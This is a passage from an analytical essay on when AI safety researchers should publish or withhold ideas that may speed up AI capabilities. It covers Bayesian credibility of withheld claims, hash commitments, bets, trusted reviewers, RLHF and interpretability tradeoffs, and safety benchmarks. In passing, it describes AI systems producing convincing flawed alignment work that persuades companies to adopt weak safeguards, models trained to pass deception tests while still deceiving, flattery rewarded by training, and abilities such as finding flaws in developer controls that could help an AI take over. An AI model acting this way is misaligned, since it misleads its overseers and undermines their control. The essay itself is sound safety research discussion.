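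Evaluators can often describe what a system does without revealing how to improve it. In 2023 Christiano's colleagues described their tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or the design of the agents. They reported how many agents had completed each task, which made it harder to compare different companies' models. A commenter had worried that easy comparisons would lead companies to compete for the best score. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

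For memory, too, the result can be separated fairly well from the method. If a new memory system lets agents finish jobs that take a person a week, a government would want to know that, but would gain little from knowing how the system searches its notes. A rival company would want to know both, and from the result alone it would still learn that a method exists, as OpenAI's competitors did when it announced o1.

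Tamsin Leake, head of research at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, doubts that even general awareness of AI's power helps. Some people who learn of it will become frightened, and others will decide to build AI. Leake thinks, without being sure, that the second group does more damage, because a single capable builder could cause a catastrophe and the cautious people would have to stop every such builder. If nobody publicises AI's power, the people who know about it will mostly be those who thought hard about it themselves, and they are more likely to see the danger. Leake's main complaint about OpenAI is that it turned its models into a product and set off a public frenzy.

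Christiano would answer that the extra builders add little, since so many people were already moving fast and running short of chips and staff. His argument is more convincing for the largest companies than for governments that have not yet started. Leake's advice is also hard to follow now that companies sell agents to anyone. It still applies to information that few people have, such as how close a particular ability is. Herd's forecast was information of that kind. He posted it on a forum where most readers were already worried about AI, which probably improved the ratio of people it alarmed to people it encouraged.

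## How far to believe a claim whose evidence is withheld

Herd wanted alignment researchers to take short timelines seriously, and his forecast could help only if they believed it. He was answering a forum question that listed three common arguments for short timelines. The first was "I'm not going to explain but I've thought about this a lot." The other two were that people at AI companies expect AGI soon, and that recent progress makes it feel close. The asker contrasted these with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median forecast gave AGI an even chance within 23 or 92 years, depending on how the question was worded.

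Someone who hears only a conclusion can't check the reasoning behind it for mistakes. Another forecaster in the same thread set out an argument step by step, starting from a test of research engineering and listing the gaps between doing well on that test and doing real research. Critics could then attack particular steps, and one replied that companies train for whatever they can measure, so progress on the gaps will be slower than progress on the test. Nobody could discuss the mechanism behind Herd's memory claim because they hadn't seen it, so the objection to that claim was the much more general one that prototypes take years to become useful.

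### What the bare claim is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after someone has made it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 researchers have thought about agent memory, and 20% of them, or 200, have found a large improvement. Of those 200, 30% announce that a large improvement is easy but won't say why, which makes 60 people. The other 800 have found nothing that works, but 10% of them think they have and make the same announcement, which makes 80. Of the 140 people making the claim, 60 are right:

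P(real, given the claim) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 43%.

The claim has roughly doubled the listener's estimate, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Share with a real improvement | Share of them who claim it | Share of the mistaken who claim it | Chance that a claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 43% |
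| 50% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 11% |

In the fourth row, people who wrongly believe they have an improvement are as ready to claim one as people who do have one, so hearing the claim should not change the listener's belief. In the last row, people with a real improvement are so careful that few of them even mention it, so hearing the claim should make the listener more doubtful than before. If a community persuades its most careful members to say nothing at all, it will mostly hear from its less careful members.

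The starting estimate depends on who is speaking and what they are claiming. Herd's two decades in computational neuroscience are a reason to start higher. In his comment, he claimed that memory would be fairly easy to improve, which was never very surprising and which published systems have since confirmed. He also claimed that better memory would soon let agents teach themselves new work. That was much more surprising, and a listener could reasonably have doubted it while believing the first claim.

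Hearing the same claim from several people helps only if they reached it separately. With the original numbers, a second independent claim about the same improvement would raise the estimate from 43% to 69%, but the estimate would stay at 43% if the second person had got the claim from the first. Herd and Helm-Burger both mentioned private discussions, so an outsider can't tell how many people reached the claim independently.

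A 43% chance that a claim is true may be enough to act on. At those odds, an alignment researcher could sensibly spend a month preparing tests for agents with better memory, but a government considering restrictions on a whole industry would want to see the evidence.

### Why silence usually counts against people

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a company knows how good its product is and its customers don't. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if companies can prove their quality cheaply, they will do so even if no law requires it, because customers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

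A simple game shows why. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either show it to a receiver or keep quiet, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is closer to the truth. If nobody shows a number, the best guess is 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs. The numbers still hidden now average 2, so senders with a 3 show theirs too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so senders with a 2 do the same. Only senders with a 1 still keep quiet, so the receiver guesses 1 when no number is shown.

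In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had people play this game for money. Senders with the highest numbers almost always showed them, but some with middling numbers kept quiet and gained by it, because receivers guessed too high. Receivers improved when they played many rounds and learned the true number immediately after each one. People who hear a claim about future AI without its evidence get almost no such feedback, since years may pass before anyone knows whether the claim was right. The results suggest they will be too trusting.

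The argument also fails when silence could have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that the manager knows anything, so managers with bad news can keep quiet and look the same as those with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a similar example, in which a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one.

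In the number game, suppose half of the senders never learn their number. Silence then no longer means that the sender has a 1. Senders who know they have a 1 or a 2 stay silent, those who know they have a higher number show it, and the best guess for a silent sender's number is about 2.6.

Concern for safety is another innocent explanation for withholding evidence, but it is harder to account for because better ideas give researchers stronger reasons to hide them. Suppose researchers' ideas are spread evenly from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and half of the researchers are cautious and hide every 4 and 5. Anyone with a 1 or a 2 then gains by keeping quiet as well. A third of the silent researchers have excellent ideas and two-thirds have poor ones, so the best guess about any of them is 2.5. Withholding for safety therefore makes unsound claims more credible, and it harms the cautious researcher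 with a 5, whom listeners treat as a 2.5.

None of this requires dishonesty, since a researcher with a weak idea may sincerely believe that it is dangerous.

### Sealing the idea

One partial remedy is to commit to an idea now and reveal it later. *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a question on LessWrong, suggested this for people who say they know how to build AGI but consider the idea an infohazard. They would register a sealed version and get credit if the idea later proved right.

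Scientists once used anagrams to claim a discovery without revealing it. Galileo published a jumble of letters that he later rearranged into a Latin sentence saying he had seen the most distant planet in triple form. The planet was Saturn, and its rings had looked to him like two more bodies. Before he revealed the solution, Johannes Kepler had rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. An anagram can fit more than one sentence, so it doesn't fully commit its author to any of them.

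A cryptographic hash function works better. It turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string or to find a second text that produces it. The researcher writes down her idea, adds about a hundred random characters, computes the hash of the whole text and posts only the hash. When she wants to reveal the idea, she publishes it with the random characters, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one she posted. The random characters stop a rival from discovering the idea by hashing thousands of likely sentences about agent memory until one matches.

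If Herd had posted a hash in December 2024, he could open it now, and readers could compare his idea with the memory systems that Google, IBM and others have published since, to see whether anyone else has found it and whether he had it first. But the hash would have given them no reason to believe him in 2024, and opening it now would not show that the idea works unless someone else had built it in the meantime. He would also need to have been specific, because "Search for whatever the agent is stuck on" would fit many later systems, including some that had little to do with what he had in mind.

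The main way to cheat with sealed claims is to seal many and open only the one that comes true. Someone who seals 20 claims, each with a 10% chance of being right, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.9²⁰). George's *Sealed predictions* describes a web tool that prevents this by opening every claim on a preset date and letting nobody delete one. Users have to trust George, who runs the tool under a pseudonym and could decrypt claims early. The tool also sends each claim to a moderation service run by OpenAI before sealing it, so it is a poor place to hide a capability idea from AI companies.

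Anthropic (2026) uses hashes on a larger scale. It has its Claude models search open-source software for security flaws, and withholds the details while maintainers prepare fixes. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries, each with the hash of one finding. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, so outsiders can count the failures. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public, so readers have to trust Anthropic about them.

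### Predictions and bets

A researcher can also predict a result that others can check by a certain date, without describing how to achieve it. Betting on the prediction makes her state her confidence as a number and lose something if she is wrong.

Helm-Burger, who had also withheld some of his reasons for expecting AGI in about 2027, invited people who disagreed with him to bet. One of them objected that the bet would be unfair, because he would probably be dead if AGI did come soon and so was risking very little by betting against it. Neither had the money for a large bet, so they settled on reputation points. The sceptic offered 600 of his against 200 of Helm-Burger's that events in 2026–2028 would not go as Helm-Burger had described. Those odds make sense for the sceptic only if he is at least 75% confident.

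They had more trouble agreeing on a bet about the next twelve months. Helm-Burger suggested an existing question about whether AI would be improving itself, but the sceptic turned it down because a yes would not have shocked him. A bet is useful only when the two sides expect different outcomes, and people who disagree about AGI can agree about most of what will happen before it arrives.

For the memory claim, Herd could have bet that by the end of 2026, adding memory would raise an agent's success rate on some public test by a stated amount. Going by the published systems, he would have won at five percentage points and probably lost at twenty. But winning would have shown that he was right about how fast memory would improve, not that he had an idea of his own, because someone who knew only the published work could have made the same bet. Betting on rapid progress also gives a researcher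 an unfortunate incentive to publish the method, since doing so could help her win.

### Trusted readers

A third remedy is to show the evidence to someone listeners trust, who reports only a verdict. Unlike a hash, this helps immediately. If the initial estimate is 43%, as in the first example, and the reviewer approves 90% of real improvements and 20% of mistaken ones, approval raises the estimate to 77%. If the reviewer is a friend who approves 60% of the mistaken ones, approval raises it only to 53%.

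In April 2026 Anthropic said that more than 99% of the security flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so it could not describe them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. A random sample of 198 would be enough to estimate the share of valid findings to within about seven percentage points, but outsiders couldn't easily judge whether the reviewed cases were typical.

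By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%). This removes much of the doubt about whether the flaws are real. It is weaker evidence of how much they matter, because the confirmed total includes flaws that other people had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also chose and engaged the firms, and it has sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without this check.

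The memory claim would need a different kind of reader, one who could run the same agent with and without Herd's method, on tasks Herd hadn't chosen, and report the gain. A reader who only discussed the idea with him could only judge whether it sounds plausible, and plausible memory designs have sometimes made agents worse. The best-qualified readers may work for AI companies, because outside evaluators seldom build memory systems themselves. Each additional reader could also leak the idea.

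### Proving a result without showing the method

Cryptography can make the trusted reader unnecessary. In March 2026 Google said it had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies using far fewer computing resources. It wanted people to replace that cryptography in time, but didn't want to give attackers instructions. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a claim without learning the secret behind it (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

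Google kept secret a circuit, which is a list of operations for a quantum computer. It wrote a public program that ran a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resource-intensive operations. The proof showed that this program had run successfully on some circuit Google had, and that the count was below a stated limit.

The proof was only as reliable as the program that checked it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two bugs that the security company Trail of Bits found in that program. One allowed a circuit to perform the most resource-intensive operations without adding to the count. The other allowed it to erase information in a way that no real quantum circuit can. Trail of Bits used the bugs to forge a valid proof for a circuit with none of those operations. Google's own result was unaffected, and Google repaired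 the program. Outsiders could find the bugs because the program was public, whereas nobody can inspect a private reader's judgement in this way.

The secret lasted about two months. Gidney, who had found the improvement, describes what happened in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). A French computer scientist, André Schrottenloher, read Google's earlier papers, recognised a multiplication technique that would help, and built circuits about as efficient as the hidden ones. Gidney had expected this, partly because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. He also warned that criminals and governments can learn from such a proof whom to threaten. He concluded that publishing openly would have been better.

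A proof of this kind would be hard to produce for agent memory. Every step of the computation adds to the work of producing the proof, and a model with 30 billion parameters does roughly 60 billion calculations for each token it writes. An agent may write thousands of tokens on one task. Success on fixed, public tasks could also come from tuning the agent to those tasks.

A more basic problem with every remedy that works immediately and in public is that the same evidence convinces both alignment researchers and AI companies. After five failures, the research team described earlier had only a 5% chance of succeeding on its next attempt. A bare claim as strong as the one in the first example raises that chance to 10%, and the careful reader's approval raises it to about 16%, even though nobody has told the team anything about the method. A researcher can avoid this by letting the reader report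 only to a few colleagues, but then everyone else has only the bare claim.

### Releasing the details later

The last remedy is to publish the evidence after a delay. Security researchers can publish once people have installed the fix, because the flaw is then much less dangerous. Anthropic reveals which software a finding concerns when its disclosure window closes, and readers can then check the details against the hash. A capability idea has no equivalent fix, so the researcher has no obvious time to publish. She could wait until someone else publishes the idea, when silence no longer protects anyone, but that might take years. She could also set a date in advance, though the idea might still be dangerous then. Either way, the evidence comes too late for anyone who had to decide what to work on in the meantime.

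Herd released a little more detail after four months. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he named three kinds of memory that developers could adapt for agents: managing what is in the context window, retrieving stored records, and fine-tuning the model on what it has learned. He also admitted that agents were having more difficulty than he had first feared, and that their main obstacle was general incompetence, not a lack of memory systems.

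That was enough for readers to compare his expectations with real products. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT better access to users' past conversations, and one commenter wondered whether the company was fine-tuning a model for each user. A few weeks later he concluded from its behaviour that it was using ordinary retrieval and a written summary of the user, and said he hadn't noticed any clear, large benefit. Another commenter had found that an earlier version of ChatGPT seemed more intelligent as its memory file filled up.

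## Weighing results that help both alignment and capabilities

To test the fourth premise on a particular result, a researcher has to put what safety gains from her silence and what alignment research loses by it on one scale. She can start by estimating how much publication would speed up AI:

expected months of acceleration = chance that developers use the idea × rediscovery lag × the idea's share of overall progress.

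The last factor is how much of the field's progress the idea would supply during the months when developers have it early. If an idea supplies 2% of progress and they get it six months early, they end up ahead by 2% of six months, or between three and four days. Publishing then makes sense if

safety benefit > months of acceleration × added risk per month.

The safety benefit of publishing is how much more it reduces risk than sharing the idea privately would. The estimate of added risk per month lost should account for any time regained later, when it may be worth more.

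### An ordinary idea and a rare large one

| | Chance of use | Lag | Share of progress | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration A: an ordinary idea | 30% | 6 months | 2% | 0.036 months (about a day) |
| Illustration B: a rare large idea | 1% | 12 months | 50% | 0.06 months (nearly two days) |

Both rows could describe the same finding. A researcher might think her finding has a 30% chance of helping developers slightly and a 1% chance of changing how everyone builds AI. The expected acceleration is then 0.096 months, or about three days, and more than 60% of it comes from the 1% chance.

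All six inputs are guesses. There is some evidence about lags, and she could look up how often developers used similar results in the past, but she has almost no evidence for the share of progress or the 1% chance of a large idea. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance by thinking about it, but the figure in Illustration B would be about four hours with the first and five and a half days with the second.

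Experience with earlier publications doesn't help much either. The two alignment researchers who listed the benefits of publishing work on the inside of neural networks also warned that publishing five minor results without harm doesn't show that a major one would be safe. They added that the benefits are as uneven as the harms. A single breakthrough could matter more to alignment than everything before it, and could also be what companies most want.

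Suppose, as another guess, that each month of acceleration adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Three days of acceleration would then add about one chance in 5,000, and publication has to lower the risk by more than that. Most papers probably achieve much less, since a thousand papers that each just passed this threshold would together remove about 19 percentage points of risk.

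If another group would publish an idea in six months anyway, publishing it now does less harm but also less good, because safety researchers gain only six months' use of it. The short lag makes the decision matter less but leaves the balance of benefit and harm about the same, so it is a weaker argument for publishing than it seems. The balance changes if companies would find the idea in that time but keep it to themselves. Publishing would then speed them up by six months at most, while outside safety researchers might get something they would otherwise have lacked for years.

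### Why a good ratio isn't enough

Work that helps alignment much more than capabilities can still reduce safety overall. Researchers often use that ratio to decide whether work is fit to publish, but it leaves out the safety work that happens outside alignment research. Suppose a method advances alignment research by three days and capabilities by one. Lawmakers, whose work the method doesn't speed up, then have one less day to prepare. Whether the trade is good depends on how much safety relies on alignment research and how much on other work, such as lawmaking. The researcher might also have been able to gain the same three days through work that wouldn't have helped capabilities at all.

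A forum exchange considered a method that would solve much of the alignment problem and add nothing to capabilities, but would not deal with models that behave well only during training. Publishing it could make things worse if several companies mistook it for a complete solution and went ahead with systems they would otherwise have held back.

Another researcher replied that the author can publish the flaws along with the method, and that most companies will go ahead with or without a solution. Someone who hides partial solutions also has to solve the whole problem without outside criticism. The first researcher largely agreed, but thought it might make sense to show some results to between five and twenty people first.

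Many alignment researchers call work dual-use if it advances both alignment and capabilities. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* focuses instead on whether a technology is an important prerequisite for later technologies, both ones that would improve humanity's chances and ones that would reduce them. Nobody can determine this from the work alone, because it depends on what other people go on to build.

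### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a neural network, such as which parts represent a concept or carry out a step of reasoning. It might one day let people check whether a model is deceiving them. The two researchers saw three ways for it to make AI more capable:

- An attempt to make a network easier to understand could directly make it better. In 2023 they knew of no case where this had happened.
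- A finding could give capabilities researchers the motivation for a new design.
- Interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who can see whether a network has learned a concept can correct its training sooner.

Their example of a finding that motivated new designs was Anthropic's work on induction heads. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely to follow. Two later capability papers cited this work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed that it was. One commenter admired Anthropic's research and was glad to have read it, but thought publishing it had probably been harmful. The commenter mentioned Hyena, an attempt to improve on the standard design of language models, as the kind of project such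 work inspires.

Developers did use the idea, but that settles only the first factor in the formula. The last factor depends on how much these designs have improved the models that companies sell, which companies seldom disclose.

Otherwise the record up to 2023 was reassuring, but the two researchers suspected that it wouldn't last, because they expected better interpretability tools to be more useful for both alignment and capabilities. Interpretability might have lacked side effects only because it wasn't yet much use for anything.

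Colleagues consulted about whether to publish such results disagreed widely. One wanted to publish almost everything and thought the field had far more important things to worry about. Another thought that detecting deception reliably would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. This researcher thought that understanding would probably bring huge capability gains, and wanted trusted channels and confidentiality agreements in place before anyone had it.

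A colleague who wanted the field to grow quickly thought that what people study matters more than what they publish, and that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse them. Another pointed out that many techniques make a network easier to understand but worse at its task, and thought publishing those might be especially important.

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how interpretability might succeed. If it succeeds through one deep insight, a small group could keep that insight private while holding back research only moderately. If it succeeds through software tools, secrecy would hold back research much more, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix them.

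One forum commenter who held the second view would accept capabilities arriving six months early if it meant everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Six months is about sixty times the combined acceleration in Illustrations A and B, so the benefit would have to be very large. Tools that every developer used might provide a benefit that large.

Publishing interpretability work also creates a risk that the formula leaves out. A company could train its models on a published test for deception until they passed, and some might still deceive people in ways the test didn't cover.

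### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety work that sped up AI. It trains a model to give answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, written about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing the method there.

He mainly argued that researchers can't get far with the harder problems until they have tried the simple solution. He expected RLHF to fail when a model does something that looks good to its judges but isn't. People can study that failure properly only once they have a system that learns from judges. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a person, build on the same techniques.

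Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business.

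Habryka disagreed with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano credited the success to the chat format, easy access and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

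They had little evidence to settle the question. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with reinforcement learning on predicted preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences, though other commenters noted that the models might also have had different training data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Others thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

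Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which works out to at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own contribution, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest very different views of how much the work sped up AI. Habryka was also worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, an effect that estimates in weeks don't measure.

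Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF couldn't have been good on balance, because it made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that you have to compare the size of a harm with the size of the benefits.

He was right about the logic, since the critic's argument would rule out any useful work with a side effect. But he quantified only the harm, so a reader who accepts his estimate of a few days still has to guess how much alignment research gained from having RLHF early.

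### Skills for catching errors

In interpretability and RLHF, the gain in capabilities is a side effect. Some researchers argue that certain capability gains are themselves good for alignment.

In 2025, an alignment researcher described a scenario in which a company asks a fairly powerful AI to work out how to align the next, much more powerful one. The AI produces slop, meaning work that looks right but isn't. Nobody notices the mistake, and the company builds the more powerful system. The researcher had seen a small version of this problem when language models kept producing convincing proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. The researcher argued that an AI would be safer to rely on if it recognised what it didn't know, applied its knowledge consistently, and corrected its mistakes instead of defending them.

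The researcher then imagined having invented a method that gives language models these abilities. If the researcher keeps it secret, two years later a model persuades everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures. If the researcher publishes it, the model judges its own proposals realistically, and progress is faster but safer. The researcher accepted that such a method would almost certainly raise capabilities in general.

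A supporter of the idea suggested that a good method might advance abilities useful for safety by three days for each day it advanced dangerous ones. A critic thought the ratio was one to one, arguing that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well, and that its main deficiency is also the main difference between current AI and dangerous AI. If so, alignment researchers could get better assistants by waiting six months, but that wouldn't make them any safer.

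The researcher replied that the most dangerous AI is one that does very well on everything people can easily test but fails abruptly on harder problems, because people will trust it too much. AI whose performance declined gradually as problems got harder would give them some warning. But the researcher conceded that this helps only if companies take it seriously when their AI expresses uncertainty. If they would go ahead regardless, sharing almost any capability insight with them is a bad idea.

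Herd made a similar case in 2026, in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as deciding to double-check an answer. Herd relied mainly on a November 2025 study that compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more time planning how to think, while models often repeated checks they had already made. In the same study, prompting models to use the kind of thinking that best suited each problem improved their performance substantially in some cases and worsened it almost as often.

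Herd expected better metacognition to make a model's behaviour more consistent. A model that reviewed its decisions might notice, for instance, that cheating on a test goes against most of its training. He also hoped for AI research assistants that could read hundreds of alignment papers and report which arguments really answer which objections.

He explained in a footnote that he had been unsure whether to write about this. He did so because others were already working on it, and because he thought the benefit of understanding what it meant for alignment outweighed the harm of slightly speeding up capabilities. He admitted that even a slight speed-up could be disastrous, though a small advantage for alignment could also be decisive.

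In December 2024 he had withheld an idea about memory, but here he mostly described techniques that other groups had already published. The rediscovery lag for those was zero, so the main thing he could reveal was the suggestion that they deserved more attention. He also named two biases that anyone making this decision should check for: researchers want to publish because it brings recognition, and they tend to overestimate how much their ideas would advance capabilities.

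Herd acknowledged that better metacognition would also make a misaligned system more competent at pursuing the wrong goals. One commenter said that models learn to flatter people because training rewards flattery. Better self-checking might therefore remove errors from code, where tests expose them, but leave most of the slop in conversation. Herd agreed that training would still reward flattery.

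*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum post from 2026, opposes deliberately speeding up the AI capabilities that alignment research needs. It argues that the same AI weaknesses hold back safety and capabilities research, so fixing them speeds up both and leaves less time to make AI safe. It also argues that AI's lack of skill may not be the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to it, since people would first need reasons to trust it.

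A researcher who works on making models better at philosophy argued that recordings of philosophers' discussions might improve a model's philosophy but do little for its ability to design AI. Similarly, someone who speaks Ainu, a language with very few speakers, could make models much better at Ainu without making them much better at anything else. The researcher also thought that companies already push so hard on the skills needed for AI research that outsiders can add very little. The researcher was more worried about abilities that would help an AI take over and that no company is trying to train, such as finding flaws in the controls that developers place on it.

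This fits the formula, because one more contribution has a short lag and a small share when a hundred teams are already working on a capability, while both can be large when nobody is. This is awkward for safety researchers, who usually look for neglected topics.

### Publication and deliberate misuse

A published result can also help people who want to misuse AI. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps such attackers more than the defenders trying to stop them. Attackers gain most if they couldn't have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, and if they can understand the research and need little else to act on it. Defenders gain most if the problem is new to them, if publication brings more people to work on it, and if an effective solution exists and can spread easily.

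People gain most from a publication when they can use its knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A strong insight matters most to expert teams that had just missed it, code matters most to weaker teams, and trained weights matter most to people who can't afford the training.

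Software flaws are well suited to disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Some AI researchers used the same reasoning to defend releasing language models.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the reasoning applied less well to AI, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no patch can change that. A system to detect fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. If its makers published it, attackers could train their own systems to evade it.

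The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. It does not consider the wider benefits of open science, which could still make publishing the better choice.

The paper suggests that the framework could also cover accidents, with careless developers in place of attackers. For agent memory, the developers to worry about are mostly AI companies, which could use a new method at once but might need some months to find it on their own. Monitoring what agents retrieve is a partial defence, but each company would have to choose to do it.

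Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This approach conflicts with a formula that uses the rediscovery lag.

Suppose ten groups find the same method in the same year. Each reasons that its own silence would gain only about a month, so all ten publish. Had they all kept quiet, the method might have stayed private for years. Estimates of how long withholding would delay a method's spread should therefore leave out rediscovery by people who would follow the same rule about publishing. They should still count rediscovery by companies that would use the method without telling anyone, because those companies aren't bound by a rule among safety researchers.

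### Measuring capability externalities

The formula would be more useful if researchers could measure how much a piece of safety work adds to capabilities. The closest attempts compare benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability. They put the test scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score for each model, using the weights that made the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

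A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers scored every safety test so that higher meant safer:

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
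| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

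Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. A company can raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model, then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

Whether calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on how researchers measure it. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

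These figures help a researcher estimate the safety benefit of her work. If bigger models will solve a problem anyway, a new method for solving it adds little. But the figures compare finished models, so they don't measure a safety method's effect on a model's abilities (its capability externality).

To find that out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the method and test both on ordinary tasks as well as safety. Even then, nobody would know who else would use the method or what new designs it might inspire.

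Later work suggests treating the correlations with caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Scores correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 when they counted only the safe records. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested.

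Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records also seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (the two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64). The pattern disappeared when 18 models were compared (0.02). Wang and colleagues also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main measure.

Safety may not be a single property that one score can measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same capability rank models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety property often don't. The paper suggests that many safety properties may have several separate parts, and doesn't attribute the disagreement to poor test design. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety tests assess the potential for harm, so GPT-5 could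 reasonably get a worse score than GPT-2, which wasn't capable enough to help anyone design a weapon.

Some risks may also grow with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general progress in capabilities would predict. Such methods are good candidates for publication because bigger models alone wouldn't have brought the same benefit.

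## Who should decide, and the rules researchers have tried

The fifth premise is that the person who holds an idea can judge whether to publish it, and can keep it secret if they decide against publishing. Estimates of harm and benefit are largely guesswork, so careful people will disagree about the same idea. If several of them hold it, the least worried person in effect decides for everyone, because one person is enough to publish it.

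*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people know an idea that would be harmful to publish. Each has an independent 10% chance of judging it safe, and will publish it if they do. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes, even if none of them is selfish or reckless.

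In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of publishing, *V*, plus a random error. For a harmful idea, *V* is below zero. If *p* is the chance that one person's error is large enough to make the idea look good, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is
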